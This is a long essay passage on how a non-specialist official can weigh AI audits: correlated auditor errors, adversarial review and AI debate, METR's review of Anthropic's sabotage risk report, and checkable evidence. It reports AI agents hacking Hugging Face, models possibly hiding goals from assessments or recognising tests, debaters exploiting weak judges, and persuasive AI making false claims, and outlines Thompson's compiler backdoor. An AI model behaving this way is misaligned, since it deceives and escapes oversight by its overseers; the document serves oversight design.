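Cedar might similarly have adopted Alder's method after testing it against five others, which would be some evidence that the method is good. But a firm that adopted it only because everyone else had would add no further evidence. Economists call this an information cascade, in which people sensibly copy those who went before them and a large crowd ends up relying on the judgement of the first few. The official therefore needs to know why the firms use the same method, as well as whether they do.

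### Nine reviewers who count as two

Most reviewers are neither copies of one another nor fully independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a formula from survey sampling to describe the cases in between. Let *r* be the correlation between two reviewers' misses. It is 0 if one reviewer's miss tells us nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same faults. Then

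effective number of reviewers = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from the variance, across faults, in the share of reviewers who miss each fault. For *n* independent reviewers who each miss a fault with probability *p*, this variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Correlation *r* between their errors multiplies it by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The effective number of reviewers is the number of independent reviewers that would give the same variance.

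Nine reviewers with a correlation of 0.44 have an effective number of 9 / 4.52, or about two. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/*r*, so reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 never count as more than two.

| Correlation of misses | 3 reviewers | 9 reviewers | 100 reviewers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.44 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
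| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

Ghanem and Al-Bander got 0.44 by working backwards from a result about AI models that act as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes.

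All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Kohli estimated that independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on about one pair in eleven. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little, because they couldn't recover information that the judges didn't have.

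Judging sentences is very different from auditing, so the official can't use these figures to estimate how closely Alder's misses match Cedar's. But the figures do show that buying AI judges from different companies doesn't reliably make their errors independent.

### Programmers who never met

People can make the same mistakes without sharing tools or communicating. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed making software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. The programs would run in parallel, and a vote among their outputs would determine the answer. This would work as well as its supporters hoped only if the separately written programs failed independently of one another.

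In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested in the 1980s whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked students at two American universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Knight and Leveson ran the resulting 27 programs on a million test cases and compared the answers with those of a program that had already passed several million tests.

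Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program, and in their preliminary analysis all of these shared faults involved programs from both universities. For example, each program had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student independently made the easy mistake of remembering only one of these possibilities.

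Knight and Leveson were cautious in their conclusions because they had tested small programs for a single problem, written mostly by people with little professional experience. They thought that several programs voting together might still be more reliable than one, though less so than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest. The question is topical again because AI models can now write many versions of a program cheaply, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with this.

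Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes two kinds of independence, deciding autonomously and having different perspectives, and thinks both are valuable. The students had the first kind but evidently not enough of the second. Two auditing firms could be in the same position. If both assume that a hidden objective will show up as a single latent, they will both miss one that the model spreads across many latents, even if their analysts have never spoken.

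### Faults that every auditor misses

The effective number of reviewers describes how much their results vary. The official cares more about the chance that they all miss the same fault, and adding reviewers may not reduce that chance below a certain level. When several safeguards fail at once for the same reason, engineers call it a common-mode failure.

Suppose a method is blind to 20 per cent of faults, so that every firm using it will miss them. Each firm also misses 12.5 per cent of the remaining faults through mistakes of its own, which brings its total miss rate to 30 per cent. If *k* firms examine the same model,

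chance that all of them miss a fault = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125^*k*

The last term soon disappears, but the 0.2 stays. The table applies this to the 200 faulty models in the earlier example.

| Firms that examine each model | Faulty models that all of them pass, if their misses are independent | Faulty models that all of them pass, if they share the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 18 | 43 |
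| 3 | 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 0 | 40 |

The official gains almost nothing by hiring more than two firms like Alder. She would do better to add one auditor with a different method, even a worse one. If that auditor missed 60 per cent of all faults, but its misses were independent of Alder's, only 36 faulty models would get past them both, fewer than would get past ten firms like Alder.

The common-mode floor is hard to measure because reviewers can also make the same mistakes when some faults are harder to find than others. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, with pointing out that results for pairs of reviewers can't distinguish the two explanations. They give an example in which each reviewer misses 10 per cent of faults and any two both miss about 5 per cent. If a shared blind spot causes this, all nine reviewers in a group of nine will still miss 4.6 per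 cent. If the faults vary smoothly in difficulty, all nine will miss only 0.9 per cent, and adding reviewers would reduce this further. The predictions begin to differ with three reviewers, so a tester measuring the floor has to give the same faults to at least three firms.

### Grading an audit by its weakest part

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an auditor's independence on three axes instead of treating the auditor as simply independent or not. Their scheme is for audits of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and covers cases where the auditor also uses AI. The "principal" axis concerns who controls the auditor. The "substrate" axis concerns how many technical components, such as the underlying model and software tools, the auditor's AI shares with the system it examines. The "evidence" axis concerns who could have altered the records.

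| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operators review their own system | Same model and tools | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different version of the model, some shared tools | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | Different model family, supplier and tools | Records that reveal later tampering |
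| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays | No shared component that learned from data | Records that also reveal fabrication at the source |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three scores. Suppose a regulator appoints the auditor, who uses the developer's model to read a report written by the system under audit. The audit scores 3 for principal and 0 for the other two, so its grade is 0, whereas averaging the scores would give it a 1.

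Ghanem and Al-Bander defend this rule by considering a developer that wants a favourable report it doesn't deserve. The developer needs only one weakness in the audit, however strong the audit is in other respects. An auditor the developer controls will sign any report, an auditor with the same blind spots will miss what the developer's own system missed, and altered records can support any conclusion.

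The argument is strongest for a complete failure, a 0 on any axis. It is weaker for the middle grades because it assumes that a 1 for principal is as bad as a 1 for substrate, which nobody has established. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this problem. In their calculations, an internal team that used a different model and the best records got a grade of only 1 but did slightly better than an audit that scored 2 on every axis. They recommend publishing all three scores, not only the lowest.

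Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an internal team using a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs would find and report only 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle see. They based this figure on parameters they chose, including a 90 per cent share of misses with a common cause and a 60 per cent chance that the team reports what it finds. They did not measure it in any real audit, and other plausible values give 2.0 to 15.7 per cent. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that nobody should quote these percentages as expected detection rates.

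The scheme compares an auditor with the system it examines. The official also has to compare auditors with one another, and can ask mostly the same questions.

### What interpretability auditors have in common

Ghanem and Al-Bander note that no one has yet measured what proportion of AI auditors' misses have a common cause. The case for expecting interpretability firms' misses to be highly correlated is based on how much the firms have in common.

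Auditors may make the same errors because they share tools. If Alder and Cedar download the same sparse autoencoder, a concept missing from its latents will be missing from both firms' reports. Training separate autoencoders might not help much. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial features, all four types of autoencoder found mainly the common ones, so a firm could switch types and still miss the rare feature that matters.

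Auditors may also share training and funding sources. Analysts who learned from the same few papers probably know the same techniques and stop searching at about the same point. A donor who worries about models seeking power will pay several firms to look for signs of it, and perhaps none of them will look for a model that quietly favours its developer's products. The firms could all report their results honestly and still miss the same problem because nobody paid them to look for it.

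Published test models can have a similar effect. Any firm can practise on the 14 planted behaviours in AuditBench, and it makes sense to do so. But if every firm improves its methods until they work on those 14, the firms will become good at the same things. Their scores will all rise, but they might also all increasingly neglect whatever the test leaves out.

AI assistants could make auditors more alike even when their backgrounds differ. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied 71 students who tried to make a shopping assistant give harmful or misleading answers. Each student had 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with three AI agents. One suggested messages to send, another looked for failures in the conversation, and the third drafted the report. About half the students started with the agents, and the rest started without them.

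The agents raised the average student's success rate from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent and the number of different strategies each student tried from 2.5 to 3.3. About half the students never succeeded in either condition, so most of the gain came from a minority.

Without the agents, the students as a group had already used every type of strategy. With the agents, the number of students who tried the typical strategy rose from 10 to 21.5. Each student therefore searched more widely, but the students' searches also overlapped more. Six students said the suggestions had anchored their thinking. One noticed that the messages she wrote after seeing a few of the agent's followed a similar style.

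The students relied even more on the agents when judging what they had found. When the failure-detecting agent reported a problem, the student put it in the same category as the agent 96 per cent of the time. In the sessions with a drafting agent, the students submitted 150 of 160 reports unchanged. They may often have agreed because the agent was right, and the study wasn't designed to separate this from deference. But some students complained that the agent reported too many problems, and one admitted to spending little time thinking about the reports written with an agent's help.

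The agents and the shopping assistant all ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, this setup would get a low grade for substrate. If Gemini failed to recognise some kind of harmful advice, the assistant might give it, the agents might not flag it, and 71 human auditors might sign reports that left it out.

Professional analysts with weeks to work would probably question an AI assistant more than students with 12 minutes did. But they also have far more material to review, as the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in found, which gives them more reason to let an assistant decide what deserves their attention. An official who receives reports from three firms should ask whether all three used the same assistant to read the evidence.

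### What the official can find out

Levy doubts that a novice can judge how far experts depend on one another, since the right amount of dependence differs between fields. But if a tester gives the same models to two firms, the official can count how often both miss the same faults, rather than rely on a general impression of the field.

Suppose two auditing firms, Alder and Cedar, examine the same 100 models, each with a different planted fault. Both firms find 70 of the faults. To judge whether a second firm is worth hiring, a client has to compare their results fault by fault, because the totals don't show whether both firms missed the same 30.

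| | Cedar finds it | Cedar misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder finds it** | 65 | 5 |
| **Alder misses it** | 5 | 25 |

If the firms' misses were independent, about 9 faults would have got past both, but 25 did. Of the 30 faults that Alder missed, Cedar caught only 5, while an independent firm with the same skill would have caught 21. The correlation between their misses is (0.25 − 0.09) / 0.21, or 0.76, so the two firms count as about 1.1 independent firms. The official can do this calculation without any knowledge of interpretability.

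She should therefore ask testers to publish results fault by fault, in a form that doesn't reveal the faults. The table covers only planted faults, and the firms' results could be more or less similar on natural ones. Estimating a correlation well also takes many different faults, and no firm has yet been tested on close to 100.

Until such results exist, she can compare what the firms disclose. Each could list the models and autoencoders it used and who trained them, the AI assistants that helped to read the evidence or write the report, the public test models its analysts practised on, and its main funders. Each could also say whether it saw another firm's findings before finishing its own. She can check whether the same name appears on two lists, but she would need a specialist to tell her whether two autoencoders with different names are effectively the same method.

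Ghanem and Al-Bander have a useful rule for missing information, which is that "unknown is not independent." If auditors won't disclose which models and tools were involved, their audit can score no higher than 1 for substrate, whatever they claim. The official could likewise treat firms that won't disclose their tools as a single firm. But even if two firms gave complete lists with nothing in common, that wouldn't prove they are independent, because the students at the two universities could have produced lists like that.

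She can also reduce the firms' influence on one another by having each submit a sealed report before it reads the others' reports and looks for mistakes in them. That would give her both of Goldman's routes to independence, a separate examination followed by a critical one. She could also choose firms that use different methods. If Alder reads activations, she might next hire a team that searches the training data or questions the model at length. That team would have blind spots too, but it would be less likely to share Alder's.

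Finally, the official doesn't have to go by the majority. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 control system in which two programs run on separate processors, and the system disconnects if their results differ by too much. In a Swedish railway system, the signals turn red when two programs disagree. The official could similarly withhold approval whenever any firm reports a fault, so one auditor with an unusual method could stop a model that the others had passed.

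This would protect her from being outvoted by firms that share a mistake, but it would also produce more false alarms. If each of three independent firms raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of sound models, at least one of them will object to 27 per cent of those models. An aircraft's crew can fly on without the system that disconnected, and a train can wait at a red signal, but the official can't delay for ever, and she still has to resolve the disagreement between Birch's warning about the model and Alder's denial.

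## Adversarial review before a judge who is not a specialist

She could try to resolve it by having the two firms argue in front of her. In adversarial review, someone competent earns a reward for finding fault with an audit, the auditor answers, and a person who knows less than either decides. Courts have long worked this way. A juror who couldn't analyse a blood sample can still follow a cross-examination showing that the laboratory switched two labels.

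In adversarial review, a challenger has to pick out a step in the audit and convince an outsider that it fails. A firm giving a second opinion examines the model and reports its own conclusion, without having to explain where the first firm went wrong. Peer review is closer to adversarial review because reviewers look for mistakes, but they usually gain nothing by finding one, and they report to an editor who knows the field.

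The reward has to depend on the judge's decision. If the official paid Birch for every objection, Birch would object to everything. The official should pay only for objections she upholds, and perhaps charge Birch for those that fail.

### Four premises

The argument for adversarial review runs as follows.

1. If an audit's finding is false, the case for it contains a flaw.
2. A competent rival with something to gain will find the flaw.
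3. The rival can show the flaw in a step that the judge can check.
4. The judge will recognise the flaw when she sees it.

So a finding that survives a challenge is probably true.

Adversarial review is attractive because recognising a mistake takes much less skill than finding one. Anyone can see that a finished sudoku has two sevens in the same row, even though few people can solve a hard one quickly. Goldman suggested that a novice could judge two experts by watching which one answers the other's points. In adversarial review, the judge also rules on one point at a time, with the evidence for it in front of her.

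Premise 1 does not hold for Alder's letter. The statement "We found no sign of a hidden objective" can be true even when the model has one, so Birch could check every step and find no error. The official first has to get Alder to make a claim that would be false if the audit were inadequate, such as that its method finds nine in ten objectives of a certain kind. Birch can then attack that claim.

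The other three premises are matters of degree, and their success rates multiply. In the earlier example, competent auditors gave clean reports to 60 faulty models and 720 sound ones, so 7.7 per cent of the clean reports were wrong. Suppose a challenger finds the flaw in a wrong report 70 per cent of the time, can turn it into a checkable step in 60 per cent of those cases, and convinces the judge in 80 per cent of the cases that remain. Challenges would expose only about 20 of the 60 faulty models. If the judge also wrongly upholds objections to the reports on 10 per cent of the sound models, 5.8 per cent of the surviving reports will be wrong. Raising all three success rates to 90 per cent would reduce this to 2.4 per cent.

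### Alder and Birch before the official

Alder dismissed Birch's latent about replacing the model on the grounds that the latent responds to science fiction and that turning up almost any latent makes a model behave oddly. The official couldn't judge this reply as a whole, but she may be able to judge parts of it.

Suppose Birch disputes the point about science fiction and shows the judge the 20 texts that activate the latent most strongly. Fourteen are stories about robots. The other six are ordinary office documents, including a memo about replacing a company's chatbot with a newer one. The judge doesn't need to know what a latent is to see that the memo isn't science fiction. Alder might object that Birch chose a convenient collection of texts to search, in which case the firms could agree to repeat the search on a collection that neither picked.

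They can test Alder's other point by turning up 50 latents chosen at random and counting how many make the model withhold information, as it did in Birch's experiment. If 40 do, Birch's experiment means little, but if only two do, Alder's explanation looks weak. The official can read the count, but she can't tell whether the analysts turned up the random latents by a comparable amount, because latents differ in how strongly they normally activate. The firms should therefore agree on how to measure that amount before they see any results.

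If Birch wins both points, the official learns that Alder's reply was wrong, but this doesn't show that the model has a hidden objective, because any model that can discuss software upgrades must somehow represent the idea of replacing a model. She would still have good reason to stop relying on Alder's reassurance until someone explains the latent better.

### Debate as a formal proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a similar arrangement for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to judge directly. Two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the system that won. The proposal depends on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

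A counting dispute shows how a weak judge could settle a long argument. Suppose Alder claims that a latent activated on 40 of 1,024 transcripts, and Birch knows that the true number is 60. Alder must split the transcripts in half and give a count for each half, say 20 and 20. At least one of these counts must be wrong. Birch picks a half with a wrong count, Alder splits it again, and so on. After ten rounds a single transcript is left, and the judge only has to check whether the latent activated on that one.

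The same idea works for many arguments that break down into smaller claims. In theory, if both sides play perfectly, a judge who can check only short steps can settle any problem a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it would take. Irving and his co-authors had tried the method only on simple images, and said that finding out whether it worked with human judges would take much research.

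The theory also assumed an honest debater with enormous computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest side might have to simulate an exponential number of steps, which for a problem of size 50 could mean 2^50, or about a million billion. They designed versions in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, such as 50², or 2,500, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

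### When nobody can find the flaw

Birch won the counting dispute because it could identify which half was wrong. In an obfuscated argument, a debater breaks a false claim into so many smaller claims that nobody can locate the false one, possibly not even the debater. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) notes that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments by Barnes.

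Suppose Alder supports "this model has no hidden objective" with 1,000 claims, each that some group of latents is harmless. Birch is fairly sure one of them is false but doesn't know which. If the rules require Birch to name it, Birch has to guess, and will probably lose to a bad argument. Premise 2 then fails, even though Birch is competent, motivated and right.

In prover-estimator debate, the challenger doesn't have to name the false claim. The prover, here Alder, breaks the conclusion into smaller claims, and the estimator, Birch, gives each one a probability. Alder must then choose one probability and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim.

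If the 1,000 claims are independent and Birch gives each a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. Birch can therefore doubt the conclusion without rejecting any single claim. To win, Alder has to show that Birch underrated a particular claim, and it can't do that if it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

An honest prover can lose under this method. Suppose Alder's argument is sound and the correct probability for each claim is 99.99 per cent. The chance that all of them are true is then about 90 per cent. The dispute depends on a difference of 0.09 percentage points per claim, which is probably too small for anyone to establish. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on such tiny differences. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* shows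 that safety doesn't require stability, because an honest estimator can defeat a dishonest prover's false argument without it.

This trade-off is right for the official because the rules protect her from false reassurance, even though they may also prevent Alder from proving that a sound model is sound. She should be suspicious of any audit whose conclusion depends on a thousand separate judgements that are each almost certain. But the theorems describe ideal players and a judge who can reliably settle the last small claim, so experiments are needed to find out whether real people can do this.

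### What happens with real judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on ten scientific and technological developments that few of them knew much about. For each question, participants chose between a true and a false statement and said how confident they were. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 then defended one statement each, in three turns of up to 100 words, and the participants chose again.

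In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single copy argued for either the true or the false statement while the judge asked it questions. The official is in a similar position when she has only Alder's letter, though a real auditor usually tries to be right. The table also includes some tests with AI models as judges.

| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
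| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Human judges became more accurate after debate but not after consultancy. However, those in the debate condition began below 50 per cent, so even random answers the second time would have raised their score. Their final error rate of 42 per cent is more informative, because it means that one lay judge who listens to one debate does only slightly better than chance.

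Two findings could help an official judge more reliably. Judges who were more confident after a debate were right more often. When Carro and colleagues kept only the answers given with at least 85 per cent confidence, 75 per cent were correct, but these were little more than a quarter of all answers. An official who is unsure after a debate should treat the question as still open. Several judges voting separately also did better than one, but letting judges discuss the debate with each other brought no improvement.

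AI models had mixed results as judges, so the official has reason to be cautious about letting one judge the dispute for her. When the experimenters told Claude Sonnet 4 to begin with a false general belief, its accuracy fell from 13 per cent before the debates to 8 per cent after them. In groups of seven copies of that model, judges in the minority gave up correct views more often than they corrected wrong ones. The reverse was true in groups of different models.

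The AI judges may have had little to learn, because most already knew the answers. Earlier experiments support this explanation. According to Carro and colleagues, short debates in 2022 didn't help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate with a hidden text also helped weaker AI judges. Kenton and colleagues found the same year that, without a hidden text, debate did not consistently work better than letting the judge answer alone.

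A debate also needs debaters who know more than the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used debate to help a weaker AI judge grade a stronger model's answers. Debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper also cites a study of four games in which debate was the most successful method tested, but every method worked less often as the supervised system became stronger.

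Alder and Birch have seen activations that the official hasn't, so her case is more like the experiments with a hidden text, but a passage from a story is much easier to understand than a table of activations. The questions in Carro and colleagues' experiment also didn't require long chains of reasoning, and no domain experts had checked the statements. None of these studies tested whether a lay judge can settle a dispute about a model's internals.

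### Judges who reward polish

A judge might side with whoever argues better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants, and so became less accurate. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which AI debaters trained against a weaker judge learned to exploit its mistakes.

The best evidence about people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a study by researchers at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than these debaters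 did. In a separate test, an AI model was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising money for charity.

The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They produced 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the models had to write at human speed and length, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Under those limits, the number of checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

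This is a serious problem for premise 4, but each conversation in the study had only one persuader. A rival could have pointed out the false claims. The participants were also forming opinions about policy, which had no answer key, so the study can't show how often persuasion would lead a judge to the wrong answer. The effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, though an official can rarely wait that long.

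The review's rules should therefore limit how much each firm can submit. If Alder used an AI model to make 37 claims and Birch had room to answer only 12, the other 25 would go unanswered, whether or not they were true. The official could give both firms the same number of words and let them argue about only one step at a time. She could also let both use the same AI model to write their arguments, so that a large developer couldn't win just by having a better model.

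### What METR's review of Anthropic changed

Real reviews of AI companies have some of these features. In February 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) graded each major claim on the quality of the information, the strength of the reasoning, and whether METR agreed with it.

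Two of these grades bear directly on Alder's letter. METR agreed with Anthropic that its assessment, which included interpretability work, had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, but disputed how much that finding showed. Anthropic also claimed that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment, and METR graded that claim "Uncertain". METR thought that the model could probably recognise artificial test scenarios, and it listed bad behaviour that the assessment had missed.

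Some of METR's other objections required no technical knowledge to understand. Anthropic had partly relied on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, even with better tools. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had originally said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers only after someone followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. An official could check the original answers in a document that Anthropic had published with the model.

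METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks after receiving the report. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. It kept its three significant objections to the claim that the model couldn't hide its goals. Neither side changed its view of the overall risk, though METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

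METR's review improved the reasoning and showed readers which part of the case was weakest. It was not a full adversarial review, because METR gained nothing from finding faults and graded the claims itself, with no separate judge. METR also dropped several objections after Anthropic answered them in private. That may have been right, but outsiders couldn't see all of the answers.

Anthropic could also veto publication. METR reported only one minor wording change, made for confidentiality, and it wants to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future. Even an unused veto makes a published review less reassuring, since readers can't know whether a harsher one would have been published.

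### Two accounts of the Hugging Face incident

In August 2026, OpenAI and a team from METR and Redwood Research published separate reports on the Hugging Face break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the length of OpenAI's report as 37 pages and the outside team's as 91. The two reports were not written as answers to each other, so comparing them is not the same as comparing two sides of a dispute.

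METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the joint report, didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation or the measures OpenAI planned to take afterwards. The outside team hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and its agreed scope didn't include checking OpenAI's claims. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment informed its own analysis. Readers therefore got two overlapping accounts, with no exchange in which either side had to defend a disputed step.

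By pointing out gaps in the evidence, the outsiders increased the number of transcripts they could examine from about 285 to about 1,300. A reader relying only on OpenAI's account would probably not have known that anything was missing.

METR and Redwood disclosed that the AI agents that did much of their analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They also reported that the agents often adopted the point of view of the transcript they were reading, and in one case failed to make clear that an action was malicious. The investigators didn't catch the agents lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed a lie.

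The public also saw less of the evidence than OpenAI did. The team's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased others. The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticized OpenAI's own report for containing almost no verbatim extracts. OpenAI may have had good commercial reasons for the limit, but a judge who reads a paraphrase has to trust the person who wrote it, which premise 3 was supposed to make unnecessary.

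### What a challenger needs

A government can do much to make the premises true. For the first to hold, it must require auditors to state what their methods would have detected, and how often, so that a rival has a claim to refute.

The second needs a challenger who has the same version of the model as the auditor, the auditor's tools and results, and enough time. Six days wasn't enough for the team at OpenAI to read its material without relying on AI agents it distrusted. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. The developer shouldn't be able to cut off the challenger's access or funding in response to an objection. The official should also choose a challenger who doesn't share the auditor's blind spots.

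The third premise holds only if the challenger has the right to show the judge the original evidence. The judge could read confidential material in private and publish only her decision and her reasons. Citizens would then have to trust her, but she wouldn't have to rely on a developer-approved summary.

The fourth depends on how she runs the hearing. Equal limits on length, tests agreed in advance and several judges who vote separately should help. She also has to decide beforehand what happens if she can't tell who is right. If a missed fault would do more harm than a delay, Alder should bear the burden of proof, and an unresolved objection should postpone approval. The reward for upheld objections would then need to come with a penalty for frivolous ones. Otherwise, a competitor of the developer could pay Birch to keep objecting indefinitely.

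These rules can't guarantee that anyone will find the flaw, because adversarial review is best at exposing mistakes that some specialist can already see. If no one in the field has a method for detecting a certain kind of objective, Birch will have nothing to point to, and Alder's claim will stand.

It also depends on evidence that both sides accept as genuine. When Birch showed the official a memo that had activated the latent, she could see that it wasn't science fiction, but she had to take Birch's word for the activation. If Alder reran the test and got the same result, she would have good reason to believe it, because Alder would gain by denying it. If Alder got a different result, the firms would accuse each other of inventing data, and she couldn't tell who was right by reading the memo.

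## Evidence that can be checked without trusting the auditor

Alder and Birch could settle their argument about the activation if either produced a record that nobody could have faked. Computer scientists have several ways of making such records. Ideally, the official would have to trust only a short program that anyone could read and run to check the record, not the firm that made it.

### Small checkers

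Evidence could be checked without trusting the auditor because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. It takes some searching to discover that 9,991 is 97 × 103, but only one multiplication to confirm it. Mathematicians can make a proof easy to check by writing it as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an agreed starting point or follows from earlier statements by one of a few fixed rules. A program called a proof checker confirms that every step obeys a rule. This is mechanical, so the program can be short, perhaps a few thousand lines of code. If a sound checker accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the starting points, even if a dishonest person or an unreliable AI model wrote the proof.

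The official then has to trust the checker. Many programmers can read a few thousand lines, and people with opposing interests can write their own checkers and compare results. But before a computer runs the code that people read, another program, a compiler, translates it into machine instructions.

Ken Thompson explained the danger in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Someone alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it translates the program that logs users in. They also make it recognise its own source code and add both alterations whenever it translates a new version of itself. They can then delete the alterations from the source code, so anyone who reads the code of either program will find nothing wrong, but each new copy of the compiler will still contain them. A compiler could corrupt a proof checker in the same way, by making it accept one particular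 false proof.

In the 2000s, David A. Wheeler developed a partial answer called diverse double-compiling. You translate the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler. The resulting compiler's instructions differ from the suspect's, but it should behave as the source code specifies. You then use this new compiler to translate the same source code again, and compare the result with the suspect compiler bit by bit. If they match, the suspect contains nothing that isn't in its source code, unless the unrelated compiler contains a matching trick.

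An attacker would now have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in compatible ways, instead of just one compiler. For the same reason, the official benefits from an auditor who uses a different method. A match still doesn't show that the source code is harmless or that the processor is sound.

### Four ways to support a disputed activation

The simplest way to check whether the chatbot memo activated Birch's latent is to let other people repeat the analysis. If the developer has released the model's weights, Birch can publish the memo, the autoencoder and the code so that any university can do so.

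This would show whether those weights and that memo produce a high activation, but not whether the developer's public service uses the same weights. The numbers might also differ slightly between machines because the results of ordinary computer arithmetic depend on details such as the order of additions (Solberg 2026, *Sable*). The firms should therefore agree beforehand how large a difference to accept. To reduce the data such comparisons require, *TOPLOC* compresses activations into a fingerprint of 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or pieces of words. In its tests, the fingerprints detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms.

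If the weights are secret, the firms can at least make later changes to their records detectable. A standard formula computes a short string, called a digest, from a file, and the digest almost certainly changes if the file does. Suppose Alder has 1,024 test records. It computes a digest for each, combines the digests in pairs, computes a digest for each pair, and repeats this until only one is left. It signs this last digest and gives it to an outside witness. If Alder later edits any record, the last digest will no longer match the witness's copy. A reader can check one record against that copy using only ten other digests, without seeing the other 1,023 records.

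This would show that nobody changed the records after the witness received the digest, but it would not detect an activation that Alder had made up before then.

Attested execution, as described in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), is meant to prevent this. A processor sets aside a protected region of memory that even the machine's operating system can't read. It computes a digest of the program in that region, then signs a report containing the digest and a fresh number from the person checking, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The person checking can trace the signature to the processor's manufacturer.

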